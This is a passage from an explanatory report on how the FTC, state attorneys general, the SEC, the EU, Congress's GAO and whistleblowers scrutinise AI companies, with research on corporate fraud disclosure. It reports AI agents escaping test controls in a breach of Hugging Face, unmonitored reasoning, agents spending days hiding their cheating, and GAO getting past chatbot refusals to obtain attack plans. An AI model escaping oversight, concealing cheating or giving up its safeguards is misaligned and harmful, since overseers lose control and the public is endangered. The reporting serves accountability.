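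The company's lawyers meet FTC staff, normally within two weeks, to discuss what the company can produce and when. If they can't agree, the company has up to 20 days from receiving the demand to ask the commissioners to narrow or cancel it. These petitions are normally public, which gives a company that wants to keep the investigation quiet a reason to negotiate. If the company still refuses, the FTC's own lawyers can ask a federal judge to enforce the demand, and disobeying the judge is contempt of court. Once the staff have their evidence, they recommend closing the case, settling it or suing.

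The FTC can issue a 6(b) order for a study without identifying a suspected violation. The commissioners vote on the questions and the recipients, who often have 45 days to answer in writing. A company that ignores the order faces a daily fine, starting 30 days after the FTC notifies it that it has missed the deadline. The agency usually limits a study to nine companies or fewer, because sending the same questions to ten would require approval from the White House budget office. It can publish what it learns, but not trade secrets or confidential commercial information.

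The FTC generally can't fine a company for a first unfair or deceptive act, but it can obtain an order and then seek more than $50,000 for each violation of it. In 2019 Facebook, now Meta, agreed to pay $5 billion to settle charges that it had broken an earlier privacy order. The settlement also required Mark Zuckerberg to personally certify the company's compliance every quarter, with possible civil and criminal penalties for a false certification. No Senate committee can impose a duty like that on a chief executive. But two of the five commissioners voted against the settlement, partly because it released Facebook's executives from liability for past conduct.

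### What the FTC has learned about AI companies

In July 2023 *The Washington Post* published a 20-page demand that the FTC had sent to OpenAI. The agency asked how the company handled false statements by ChatGPT about real people, and asked about a bug that had exposed some users' chats and payment details. Altman said it was disappointing that the demand had leaked and promised to cooperate. More than three years later, no public outcome is known.

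In January 2024 the FTC sent compulsory orders to Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Anthropic and OpenAI for a study of AI partnerships. O'Brien (2024), in *FTC opens investigation into Big Tech's partnerships with leading AI startups*, quotes Lina Khan, then the FTC's chair, saying the agency would examine whether the deals gave dominant firms "undue influence". The staff report of January 2025 found that investors had obtained rights to be consulted or to exercise some control, as well as access to sensitive technical and business information. The AI developers had also committed to spend much of the money they raised on their investors' cloud services. The report warned of risks to competition but did not accuse anyone of breaking the law. Outsiders learned more from it about who could influence the leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic than either company had volunteered, but it required no changes.

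The current inquiry could have greater consequences. On 30 September 2026 the FTC confirmed that it was investigating AI companies over potential harm to consumers. *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that this came one day after technology leaders signed the White House's accord on self-regulation. The FTC had opened the inquiry during the summer, before the accord. An official told Reuters that the inquiry covers the whole industry, including METR, which helped investigate the Hugging Face breach.

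On 14 October the FTC sent civil investigative demands to OpenAI and Anthropic, as its spokesperson confirmed in CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. Each demand is more than 50 pages long and covers records on safety incidents, safeguards, privacy policies and marketing. The marketing records matter because the FTC has no general AI safety law to enforce. If a company told customers that it tested its models securely and its records contradict this, the agency could call the claim deceptive.

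On 26 October, the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, as first reported in Curi's *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026). The agency didn't say which executives. Infobae's *Directivos de Anthropic van a declarar en investigación sobre la seguridad* (2026) adds that people at other AI companies received similar demands, though the agency would not confirm whether OpenAI's executives were among them. By 4 November, the FTC had announced no testimony dates or legal action.

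Anthropic filed for its stock-market listing on 26 October, the same day the FTC demanded testimony. In the filing, it warned investors that the inquiry could bring significant costs and force changes to the design of its models. Such warnings are partly routine legal caution, but a company selling shares can't easily dismiss an investigation that could force it to change its product.

Including METR could also help the FTC. OpenAI redacted some of the findings METR could share publicly, but a private agreement like that would not normally excuse METR from a compulsory demand. However, if outside evaluators come to expect federal investigators to use their notes, companies may become more reluctant to give evaluators access.

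### How two attorneys general set terms for OpenAI

OpenAI's nonprofit is a Delaware corporation with charitable assets in California, so both states' attorneys general could object to the company's restructuring. In December 2024 OpenAI proposed a plan that would have ended the nonprofit's control of the business. It dropped that part of the plan in May 2025, saying it had decided to do so after hearing from civic leaders and talking to the two attorneys general. Musk's lawsuit and public criticism also put pressure on OpenAI to keep the nonprofit in control, but the company gave the officials' scrutiny as a reason, which is unusually good evidence that an inquiry changed a leadership's plans.

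Bonta said that his office investigated for a year and a half and negotiated extensively before it secured concessions (California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan* (2025)). The memorandum of 27 October 2025 sets them out (California Department of Justice, 2025). On safety and security issues, directors of the new for-profit company may consider only OpenAI's mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence benefits humanity, not shareholders' financial interests. The Safety and Security Committee belongs to the nonprofit, and its chair may not sit on the company's board. The committee can halt a release even when OpenAI's risk thresholds would allow it.

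The memorandum also gives Bonta's office continuing access. Senior people from the company must be available to meet his staff every quarter, and members of a nonprofit board committee must be available twice a year. OpenAI must give the office 21 days' notice before the nonprofit consents to a change in who controls the company, a change of mission or a reduction in the nonprofit's powers. Bonta can hire experts to review those transactions at OpenAI's expense. Either side can take a dispute to the San Francisco Superior Court, and OpenAI can't end the agreement without the attorney general's consent.

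Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, obtained similar commitments. JD Supra's *CA and DE AGs Secure Safety and Oversight Commitments* lists the nonprofit's exclusive authority to appoint and remove the company's directors, and continued access to OpenAI's research.

These terms bind the leadership more tightly than a promise to senators does, but they leave much to OpenAI's discretion. An attorney general gets twenty-one days' notice of a change of control but cannot veto it, so one who objected would still have to persuade a judge. Route Fifty's *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025) reports that OpenAI didn't answer questions about how it would keep the nonprofit independent, although the two boards share most of their directors.

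### Has OpenAI kept to the terms?

The best information comes from critics, who have studied the agreement closely but want it to be stricter.

| Condition | Evidence by autumn 2026 |
|---|---|
| The safety committee can delay or halt a release | Its chair, Zico Kolter, testified that it had formally asked for a delay twice |
| A second director serves only on the nonprofit's board within a year | The nonprofit appointed Paul Christiano on 9 September 2026 |
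| The company provides the staff and resources the nonprofit reasonably needs | Critics could find no staff dedicated to overseeing the company |
| The company publishes an annual report on its mission | The first was due around the end of October 2026 |
| Directors consider only the mission on safety and security | Outsiders can't verify it |

Kolter gave his evidence at the Musk trial and also said that nobody had pushed back when the committee used its authority. Not For Private Gain's *sept 2026 update* (2026), from a coalition that opposed the restructuring, called his testimony encouraging but noted that the public doesn't know when or why the delays happened. The committee had its powers before October 2025, so at least one of the delays may predate the agreement.

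Christiano was appointed about seven weeks before the deadline. *OpenAI Report Card* (2026), another critical assessment, suggests that the timing was public relations during an uproar over safety, but the deadline explains it about as well, and he now sits on the committee that can stop a release. According to the OpenAI Foundation, he is an AI safety researcher who has worked on the government's testing of models, and he attends the company's board only as a non-voting observer. He and Kolter remain the only two of the nonprofit's 11 directors who don't serve on the company's board.

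The Hugging Face breach was a harder test, because it resulted from the kind of decision the agreement covers. Not For Private Gain recounts that on 27 June OpenAI's staff connected suspicious activity to the cybersecurity test but advised that stopping it "was not required". The company's tools for monitoring its models' written reasoning were not running on that test. Nobody has said publicly whether the safety committee knew about any of this before the break-in. Its authority covers model development as well as release, so it could arguably have intervened. But part-time directors can't halt a test they don't know about, and the memorandum doesn't require the company to report each incident to them.

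### California goes to court

Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, within about a month of his investigative subpoena. The state alleges unfair competition and public nuisance, not breach of the 2025 memorandum, so the case may not show whether a court would enforce the memorandum's terms. The state also sued the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that is supposed to supervise OpenAI's safety.

California's attorney general claims in a lawsuit that OpenAI missed or ignored signs that agents were escaping while assuring the public that it tested them under strict controls (CBS News, *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*). OpenAI says it has tried to address the problem openly. No court has ruled on the claims.

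California wants $2,500 from each defendant for each proven violation, so the total depends on how violations are counted. If a judge counted 80 incidents as one violation each, the two OpenAI entities would owe $400,000 between them. The state could ask for far more by counting each misled customer as a violation, and it also wants OpenAI to give up profits from the alleged misconduct. An order to change how the company tests its models would probably matter more to Altman than any of these payments.

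Even with a subpoena, the state says it doesn't know the full extent of OpenAI's alleged violations. In the complaint, Bonta blamed the company's "lack of transparency and misrepresentations", as quoted in Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). The lawsuit should reveal more, because each side can normally demand evidence from the other before trial, but a settlement could end that process before the public sees much of the evidence.

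### What the companies told investors

The Securities and Exchange Commission can investigate whether executives misled investors, but it rarely confirms its investigations. In February 2024 *The Wall Street Journal*, citing unnamed people, reported that the agency was examining Altman's internal communications after the board said he had not been consistently candid. No result is publicly known. *OpenAI Report Card* mentions that ten state attorneys general have since asked the SEC to scrutinise Altman's business dealings as OpenAI prepares to list its shares. Their letter doesn't show that the agency opened a new inquiry.

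The evidence for an SEC inquiry into Nvidia's accounting is similarly thin. Khaleej Times, citing the *New York Times*, reports that the inquiry was in its early stages when Huang was out of office in November 2026. That report doesn't establish a violation or a connection to Huang's conduct.

California's inquiry into Nvidia is better documented because Bonta's office has discussed it publicly. On 19 November, Bonta subpoenaed the company over whether its chips or confidential information had reached China, and what it had told investors, Observer reports. When Nvidia announced Huang's reinstatement on 23 November, the office said his return left those questions open. Investors' relief and Trump's support could decide who ran the company, but they gave Nvidia no grounds to ignore the subpoena.

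### Europe can demand answers and test the model

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. It can send a developer a binding request for information that states the legal basis, the purpose and a deadline. If the developer ignores the request or supplies incorrect, incomplete or misleading information, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

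The maximum fine for contempt of Congress, by comparison, is $100,000. The European rule also covers misleading answers, which are not perjury under American law if they are literally true.

If documents aren't enough, the European Commission can evaluate the model, with access to its source code if necessary, or appoint independent experts to do so. It can then require the developer to reduce a risk, restrict the model or withdraw it from the European market. A Senate committee would have to rely on whatever the company or an outside evaluator chose to describe.

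These powers apply to models that companies offer in Europe. It is less clear how far they cover a model that a company is still testing internally in California, and the July break-in happened during such testing. A developer could delay a European release to avoid an inquiry, though it would lose customers.

### Congress's auditors test the chatbots themselves

Congress doesn't always need a company's cooperation to gather evidence. Congress's auditing agency, the Government Accountability Office, secretly tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok in the spring of 2026. Senator Maggie Hassan requested the work as the senior Democrat on the Joint Economic Committee, when her party was in the minority and couldn't issue a subpoena.

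GAO's investigators gave two of the chatbots a scenario involving mass casualties and the other two a scenario involving the electrical grid. All four at first refused requests or applied other safeguards. The investigators got around these and obtained usable information from each within 12 hours, according to MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* (2026). They then used experts and site visits to check what they safely could, and judged the plans largely viable. The agency withheld its prompts and methods and didn't say which chatbot produced which answers.

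The companies raised reasonable objections. Anthropic said GAO didn't compare the results with what someone could find without AI, so the tests didn't measure how much a chatbot adds (FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026)). GAO agreed a comparison would be useful but said measuring any gain in speed was outside the scope of its work. It also accepted that it had run too few tests to rank the products. OpenAI complained that the report didn't consistently separate ChatGPT's contributions from the investigators' own research, according to IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* (2026). SpaceXAI said it moderates paid American accounts, which GAO had used, differently from riskier free or foreign ones.

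None of these objections undermines the narrower finding that a determined user could get past each product's safeguards, because one successful attempt is enough to show that. But a test without a baseline can't establish how much danger this adds.

All four companies said they had improved their safeguards since the tests. OpenAI reran the requests behind 325 responses on its newer GPT-6 Astra model and reported more refusals and safer answers, but GAO didn't verify this. The audit ran from December 2025 to October 2026 (WFTV, *Senator vows AI hearings after watchdog gets platforms to plan terrorist attacks*, 2026), and the report wasn't public until 18 November. By then OpenAI could fairly say, as it did in Tom's Guide's *US senator readies AI safety hearings* (2026), that GAO had studied an older version of ChatGPT.

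Covert tests can show what a product does but not what its makers knew. GAO has broad access to federal agencies' records but little power to demand a private company's emails. Hassan may soon be able to subpoena such emails. She is due to become chair of the Senate Homeland Security Committee in January, and the committee's current rules let its chair issue subpoenas alone. She has also promised an early hearing on AI.

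### Delay, secrecy and political control

The California and Delaware review took a year and a half, and the FTC's partnership study took almost a year. The FTC's study of companion chatbots had produced no findings after more than a year. AI companies can release several new models in that time, so a regulator's findings may accurately describe safeguards that are no longer in use. Bonta sued four months after the Hugging Face breach, which suggests that a regulator can move faster when a company has already admitted the basic facts.

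Confidentiality makes companies more willing to hand over sensitive designs and protects people whom investigators may clear. But it also lets an agency drop an inquiry without explaining why. If the FTC found nothing wrong in its 2023 investigation of OpenAI, the public can't learn from that finding, and if it found a problem but dropped the matter, Altman didn't have to answer for it.

The president's influence over the FTC makes such silence harder to trust. Trump dismissed the agency's two Democratic commissioners in March 2025, leaving only Republicans to decide what to investigate. In his AI Action Plan of July 2025, he told the agency to review investigations begun under the previous administration so that they would not unduly burden AI innovation. That December the FTC cited the plan when it set aside a year-old order against Rytr, an AI writing company. Even a binding order may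 therefore last only as long as the agency's leaders support it.

The FTC's chair, Andrew Ferguson, also co-chairs a task force that Trump created. Infobae reports that the task force has ordered AI companies to report safety incidents immediately, which could give Ferguson useful evidence. In September, citing reviews of the logs, he said that the AI systems had followed instructions and had not acted on their own. He has also suggested that developers should be liable when tests in which they instruct agents lead to hacks, according to The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic subpoenaed by FTC over AI safety incidents and consumer harms*. So his view that the systems followed instructions doesn't necessarily favour the companies. But he expressed it before the October demands went out, and it fits poorly with METR's finding that the agents spent days hiding their cheating.

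State attorneys general don't answer to the president, though they have their own political interests. Bonta and Jennings are Democrats, and the officials who told OpenAI to preserve its records of the Hugging Face breach were Republicans. When several offices investigate a company, no single official can end the scrutiny, but the company may face overlapping demands and inconsistent rules.

Congress can also ask the FTC for what it has collected. The law that keeps companies' submissions confidential doesn't prevent the agency from giving them to a congressional committee, although the agency must notify the company of the request. From January, Democratic chairs could therefore seek the answers OpenAI and Anthropic gave the FTC in the autumn of 2026 without first fighting either company over a subpoena.

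## What does research on other industries show?

The AI industry has had only a few hostile hearings and well-documented whistleblowers, most of them in the past two years. Researchers can't separate the effect of scrutiny from other causes with so few cases. Those who study corporate fraud have far more data, including thousands of lawsuits and nearly two million reports to company hotlines. They have learned a good deal about whistleblowers but much less about hearings.

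### Who exposes fraud, and what it costs them

*Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2010) examines alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. The researchers started with shareholder lawsuits and filtered out those that looked frivolous, which left 216 cases. They then searched the news coverage, about 800 articles per case, to find who first revealed each alleged fraud.

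The company itself exposed about a third of the cases. Employees exposed 17% of the rest, more than any other group. Journalists and industry regulators exposed 13% each, auditors about 10% and the SEC 7%. When the researchers gave more weight to cases with larger fines and settlements, journalists' share rose to 24%.

Dyck and colleagues think employees are good at detecting fraud because they come across it in their work, while the SEC has to go looking for it. Some of the cases credited to journalists may also have begun with a secret tip from an employee, which the researchers could not detect. By their method, Meta's leaked chatbot rules would probably count as a discovery by Reuters, although somebody must have given Reuters the document.

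Of the 27 employees who exposed a fraud, ten concealed their names. Among the other 17, 82% said that the company had fired them, pushed them out or significantly changed their duties. That figure represents only 14 people and relies on their own accounts, though people often quote it as evidence of what whistleblowers suffer.

In the study, employees exposed 41% of the frauds in healthcare, against 14% in other industries. Healthcare companies bill the government heavily, so their employees can often seek rewards under the False Claims Act. The difference remained when the researchers allowed for two other possible explanations, that healthcare is closely regulated and that its companies have fewer layers of management. Frivolous suits were no more common in healthcare than elsewhere.

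Dyck and colleagues found no evidence that the Sarbanes-Oxley Act's protections, which came without a reward, led more employees to expose fraud, though their data ended about two years after the law passed. In the first three years, the Labor Department ruled for employees in only 13 of the 361 retaliation complaints it resolved. Most AI whistleblower laws also offer protection but no reward, and they may not persuade many employees to take the risk if employees can rarely enforce that protection.

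### Do rewards bring better information?

Higher rewards could simply attract more bad complaints. *Cash-for-information whistleblower programs* (Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos, 2021) tested this with more than 5,000 False Claims Act lawsuits filed from 1994 to 2012. Three federal appeals court rulings had made such suits more valuable to whistleblowers, but each applied in only one part of the country, so the researchers could compare courts where the potential reward had risen with courts where it hadn't.

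Whistleblowers filed 6.9% more lawsuits where the rewards rose. The extra cases don't seem to have been baseless, because the Justice Department spent 36.5% longer investigating the average complaint, and a somewhat larger share of cases settled. Employees were still as likely to report the problem inside the company first. This study has a stronger design than the healthcare comparison because judges, not the companies or their employees, decided when and where the rewards changed, but it covers only fraud against the government.

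Zheng and Nan argue that an excessive reward can reduce whistleblowing, according to McCombs School of Business' *For Whistleblowing, Bigger Rewards Can Backfire*.

Dey and colleagues also followed up to 1,168 of the whistleblowers for as long as ten years. In their lawsuits, more than a third said the company had fired them, and only 21% reported no retaliation. But the average whistleblower found a new job within about a year, and just over half of the new jobs were at least as good as the old ones. Whistleblowers' incomes were 7.3% to 8.6% lower than those of similar colleagues, a loss of up to $6,500 a year. The average expected reward of about $140,000 would cover more than two decades of that loss.

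These findings are less bleak than the earlier ones, but they probably miss some of the harm. The researchers had no tax returns, so they estimated each person's income from the median income in their neighbourhood. A whistleblower who lost half her salary but kept her house would appear to have lost nothing. The information about new jobs comes from just 89 people with profiles on a professional networking site, who may have had more successful careers than those without profiles.

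The sums also look small compared with pay at a frontier AI company. The $140,000 is about 8% of the $1.7 million in equity that Daniel Kokotajlo put at risk when he left OpenAI. An experienced AI researcher can probably find another well-paid job more easily than most people in the study could, but a new salary doesn't replace equity in the old company.

### What companies do after an employee complains

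In *The Deterrent Effect of Employee Whistleblowing on Firms' Financial Misreporting*, Wilde (2017) found that a whistleblower's allegation can improve a company's behaviour. He identified 317 listed companies whose employees had complained to the Labor Department between 2003 and 2010 of retaliation for whistleblowing. For at least two years afterwards, those companies misreported their finances less and avoided tax less aggressively than similar companies with no known complaint.

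Wilde's explanation is that managers become more careful when they know a regulator may be watching. However, *Whistleblowing Linked to Decrease in Financial Misconduct*, by POGO, a group that monitors the federal government, reports that these companies were significantly more likely to misreport before the complaints. Companies at their worst tend to improve somewhat even if nobody complains, so a comparison with better-behaved companies could exaggerate the effect. The study also leaves out employees who blew the whistle but never filed a retaliation complaint.

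Whistleblower programmes may deter misconduct before anyone complains. Chicago Booth, the University of Chicago's business school, describes research by an economist named Lee on state versions of the False Claims Act. She found that exposure to these laws reduced companies' probability of accounting fraud by 7%, and that the SEC's reward programme had a similar effect. The result suggests that counting disclosures understates the value of such laws, since some executives may avoid misconduct for fear that an employee would report it.

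A disclosure at one company can also affect its competitors. *The Deterrence Effect of Whistleblowing* (2017) examined the first leak of customer data from a bank in a tax haven. Depositors moved money out of tax havens, and shares of other banks known for helping tax evaders fell sharply, while shares of banks with no such ties did not fall. A similar effect may explain why Anthropic reviewed its test runs and disclosed three break-ins in July 2026, nine days after OpenAI admitted its own.

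Whistleblowers seem to make the consequences more serious when regulators take up a case. In *Whistleblowers and Outcomes of Financial Misrepresentation Enforcement Actions*, Call, Martin and colleagues (2018) matched 934 employee allegations with federal enforcement cases. Cases involving a whistleblower began sooner and ended in larger fines and longer prison sentences. In an earlier draft, penalties were 30% higher and prison sentences nearly twice as long, according to Compliance Week's *Study*. But employees may be more willing to speak up about the worst frauds, which would attract heavier penalties anyway. The study also leaves out allegations that regulators ignored, so it doesn't show how often whistleblowers get them to act.

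### Are internal hotlines worth having?

Most employees who see a problem report it inside the company, if they report it at all. *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (Stubben and Welch, 2020) analysed nearly two million reports to the hotlines of more than 1,000 listed American companies. It found that companies with more reports later faced fewer major lawsuits and smaller government fines.

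*Internal Whistleblowing’s Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018) gives figures from an earlier version of the two researchers' study. A company whose hotline use was one standard deviation higher, meaning well above average, had 6.9% fewer pending lawsuits over the next three years and paid 20.4% less in settlements. The researchers think managers use the reports to fix problems before anyone sues. But well-run companies may both encourage reports and give people fewer reasons to sue, and the data can't rule this out. The data also came from a company that sells hotlines.

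The same post reports that companies whose rules shield managers from shareholders were less likely to use their hotlines actively. The researchers didn't study founder control specifically, but the finding is relevant to companies like Meta and SpaceX because an executive whom nobody can dismiss has less to fear from ignoring a report.

More than half of the hotline reports concerned personnel matters such as harassment and discrimination. Only 8.1% concerned workplace safety, and 0.7% concerned accounting, the subject for which Congress had required hotlines. A large number of reports to OpenAI's Integrity Line would therefore be weak evidence that staff were using it to warn about models.

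*Internal whistleblowing systems without proper sanctions may backfire* (2023) adds that a reporting system can do harm if nothing happens to the wrongdoers. The two OpenAI employees who warned executives about poor monitoring got a reply but saw no new security measures. Colleagues who heard about that would have had less reason to send their own warnings.

### Do hearings change companies?

Most research on corporate testimony measures share prices, and the results conflict. *A source of new information?*, a thesis from the University of Texas, looked at 99 companies that testified at 117 congressional hearings between 2000 and 2005. Their shares tended to fall, with larger drops after Senate hearings and for politically sensitive companies. Even with the most damaging conditions combined, the drop was only about 1.6%.

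Ridge and three colleagues found the opposite in *Market reactions to non‐market strategy*. They studied Fortune 500 companies that testified between 2004 and 2014, according to the University of Arkansas' *Companies Benefit From Giving Congressional Testimony, Study Finds*. The companies' shares rose around the time they testified. The researchers think investors saw an invitation to testify as a sign of political influence.

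Both results could be right, because a hearing can be an interrogation or an opportunity to lobby. Sam Altman's 2025 appearance before the Commerce Committee was an opportunity to lobby, while Jensen Huang's appearance before the Banking Committee was an interrogation. Either way, the effects are small. By comparison, shares fell by an average of 2.8% over five days after employees publicly accused companies of financial misconduct, according to *Whistle-blowing target firm characteristics and economic consequences*. Shares fell by 7.3% when the allegation was earnings manipulation.

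Share prices don't measure whether a company became safer or more honest, and there is little research on that. The closest evidence is about federal agencies. Brian Feinstein, a legal scholar, reported in 2018 that their problems were less likely to recur if Congress had held a hearing about them. But Congress sets an agency's budget, writes the laws that give it power, and can delay its leaders' appointments. It has none of those powers over Altman or Mark Zuckerberg, so a hearing is likely to have less effect on a company than on an agency.

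### Wells Fargo and Facebook

The Wells Fargo case helps explain when a hearing matters. On 8 September 2016, regulators fined the bank $185 million because its employees, under pressure to meet sales targets, had opened as many as two million accounts that customers hadn't asked for. John Stumpf, the chief executive, testified before the Senate Banking Committee on 20 September. Senators from both parties attacked him, and Elizabeth Warren told him to resign. He left the bank on 12 October.

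Besides the hearing, Stumpf faced a fall in the bank's share price, inquiries by federal prosecutors, and California's suspension of some of its business with the bank. But the hearing probably affected his pay. Senators asked why he hadn't lost any of it, and he said the decision belonged to the board. A week later the board made him give up about $41 million in stock. His successor, Tim Sloan, announced his departure in March 2019, about two weeks after a hostile House hearing, while the Federal Reserve was still limiting the bank's growth.

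Frances Haugen gave thousands of pages of Facebook's internal documents to Congress, the SEC and *The Wall Street Journal*. On 5 October 2021 she told a Senate subcommittee that the company knew its products harmed some children and put profit first. Senators of both parties praised her. Facebook had paused work on a version of Instagram for children under 13 after the newspaper's first reports, before she testified. Zuckerberg kept his job. A version of the child-safety bill that her evidence helped inspire passed the Senate by 91 to 3 in 2024, but Congress still hasn't enacted the bill.

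| | Wells Fargo, 2016 | Facebook, 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| What the authorities had established | Regulators had fined the bank for the accounts | No finding on the harm to children |
| Who testified | The chief executive | A former employee, then less senior executives |
| Who could dismiss the leader | A board with no controlling shareholder | In practice, only Zuckerberg himself |
| What critics wanted most | The chief executive's departure and pay | A new federal law |
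| What followed | He left within weeks | He stayed, and no federal law passed |

The senators who wanted Stumpf gone needed only to convince a board of directors, while Haugen's supporters needed both chambers of Congress to agree on how to regulate what children see online, which raises difficult questions about free speech. The different results therefore don't show that hearings work for banks and not for technology companies. Congress didn't pass a law in response to the Wells Fargo scandal either, and in October 2017 it voted to overturn a federal rule that would have made it easier for customers to join together to sue their banks.

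The evidence against the bank was also harder to dispute. Anyone can understand an account that the customer never asked for, and investigators can count them. Facebook's internal research suggested that Instagram made some teenagers feel worse, but the company could dispute how many it affected and whether Instagram was the cause. Even so, Haugen's disclosures had consequences outside Congress. More than 40 states sued Meta in 2023 over harm to young users, and the 2025 Meta witnesses were able to build on what she had revealed.

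Like Facebook in 2021, Meta and SpaceXAI have leaders who can't be outvoted. OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia are formally more like Wells Fargo, whose board could dismiss its leader. But after OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in 2023 and Nvidia's board accepted Huang's resignation in 2026, each company took its leader back within two weeks. Stumpf was easier to replace because his employees didn't threaten to follow him out and investors didn't think the bank's value depended on him. A Senate hearing can give directors a reason to dismiss a leader, but it can't make them willing to accept the harm that losing him would do to the company.

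### What carries over to AI companies

The finding about access to information probably applies more strongly to AI companies than to the companies in these studies. A listed company has to publish audited accounts, so an investor or journalist can sometimes spot a fraud from outside. But outsiders have no comparable record of how an unreleased model behaved in testing.

The research on what happens next is harder to apply to AI companies. Fraud has a legal definition and usually leaves traces in a company's accounts, so a regulator can check a tip against the records and a court can decide who was right. When Jacob Coxon warned that AI companies were gambling with people's lives, he was making a judgement about the future, which no document can confirm.

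Other AI disclosures resemble reports of fraud much more closely. An investigator could have checked William Saunders's account of weak security at OpenAI against the company's access records. California's lawsuit against OpenAI depends partly on whether the company's public claims about its testing were true. The research on fraud is a reasonable guide to what might follow when an employee has documents showing that a company's safety claims are false, but a poor one when an employee says that the company is moving too fast.

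That difference could distort which dangers get attention. An employee who wants to be believed has reason to report a broken promise or a missing safeguard, even if she is more worried about where the technology is heading. Legislators who respond only to what they can verify may then fix the smaller problem. Rules requiring companies to write down their risk assessments would help, because an employee could show that a company had ignored its own assessment and wouldn't have to prove that the danger was real.

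### The cases nobody sees

All these studies are subject to selection bias, because they can include only cases that become public. Suppose 30 researchers at AI companies raise concerns in one year. Managers quietly fix the problems that ten of them raised, another ten give up, and the remaining ten go public. Eight of those who go public lose their jobs, and nobody else is dismissed. A study of the public cases would find that 80% of whistleblowers lost their jobs, although only 27% of those who raised a concern did.

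The bias can also lead researchers to underestimate the risks of speaking up. Dyck and colleagues point out that people who speak up presumably expect to gain more than they lose, so the losses researchers observe may be smaller than those that kept everyone else quiet. Similarly, nobody knows how many colleagues of Coxon and the dismissed OpenAI researchers had similar concerns and either resolved them or kept silent.

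The same three economists later studied how much fraud goes undetected. When the accounting firm Arthur Andersen collapsed in 2002, its clients had to hire new auditors, who examined the books afresh whether or not anyone suspected a problem. In a 2023 study, the economists compared how much fraud came to light at those companies and at others, and estimated that only about a third of corporate fraud is normally detected. Outside evaluators with broad access could provide a similar comparison for AI companies if they examined a random sample of tests, not only those that had already gone wrong.

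It will take longer to measure whether hearings and publicity encourage more insiders to come forward. *The Effects of Regulators Press Releases on Employee Whistleblowing* (Heese and Leonelli, 2025) tested a similar question in workplace safety. The federal safety agency issues a press release when a company's penalty exceeds a certain amount, so the study compared employees' tips in counties where a violation got a press release with tips in counties of the same state where the penalty fell below that amount. It used 554 press releases from more than 20 years. The AI industry has only a handful of large companies and a few major hearings, and those hearings often coincided with lawsuits, leaks and new incidents, which makes their effects hard to separate.
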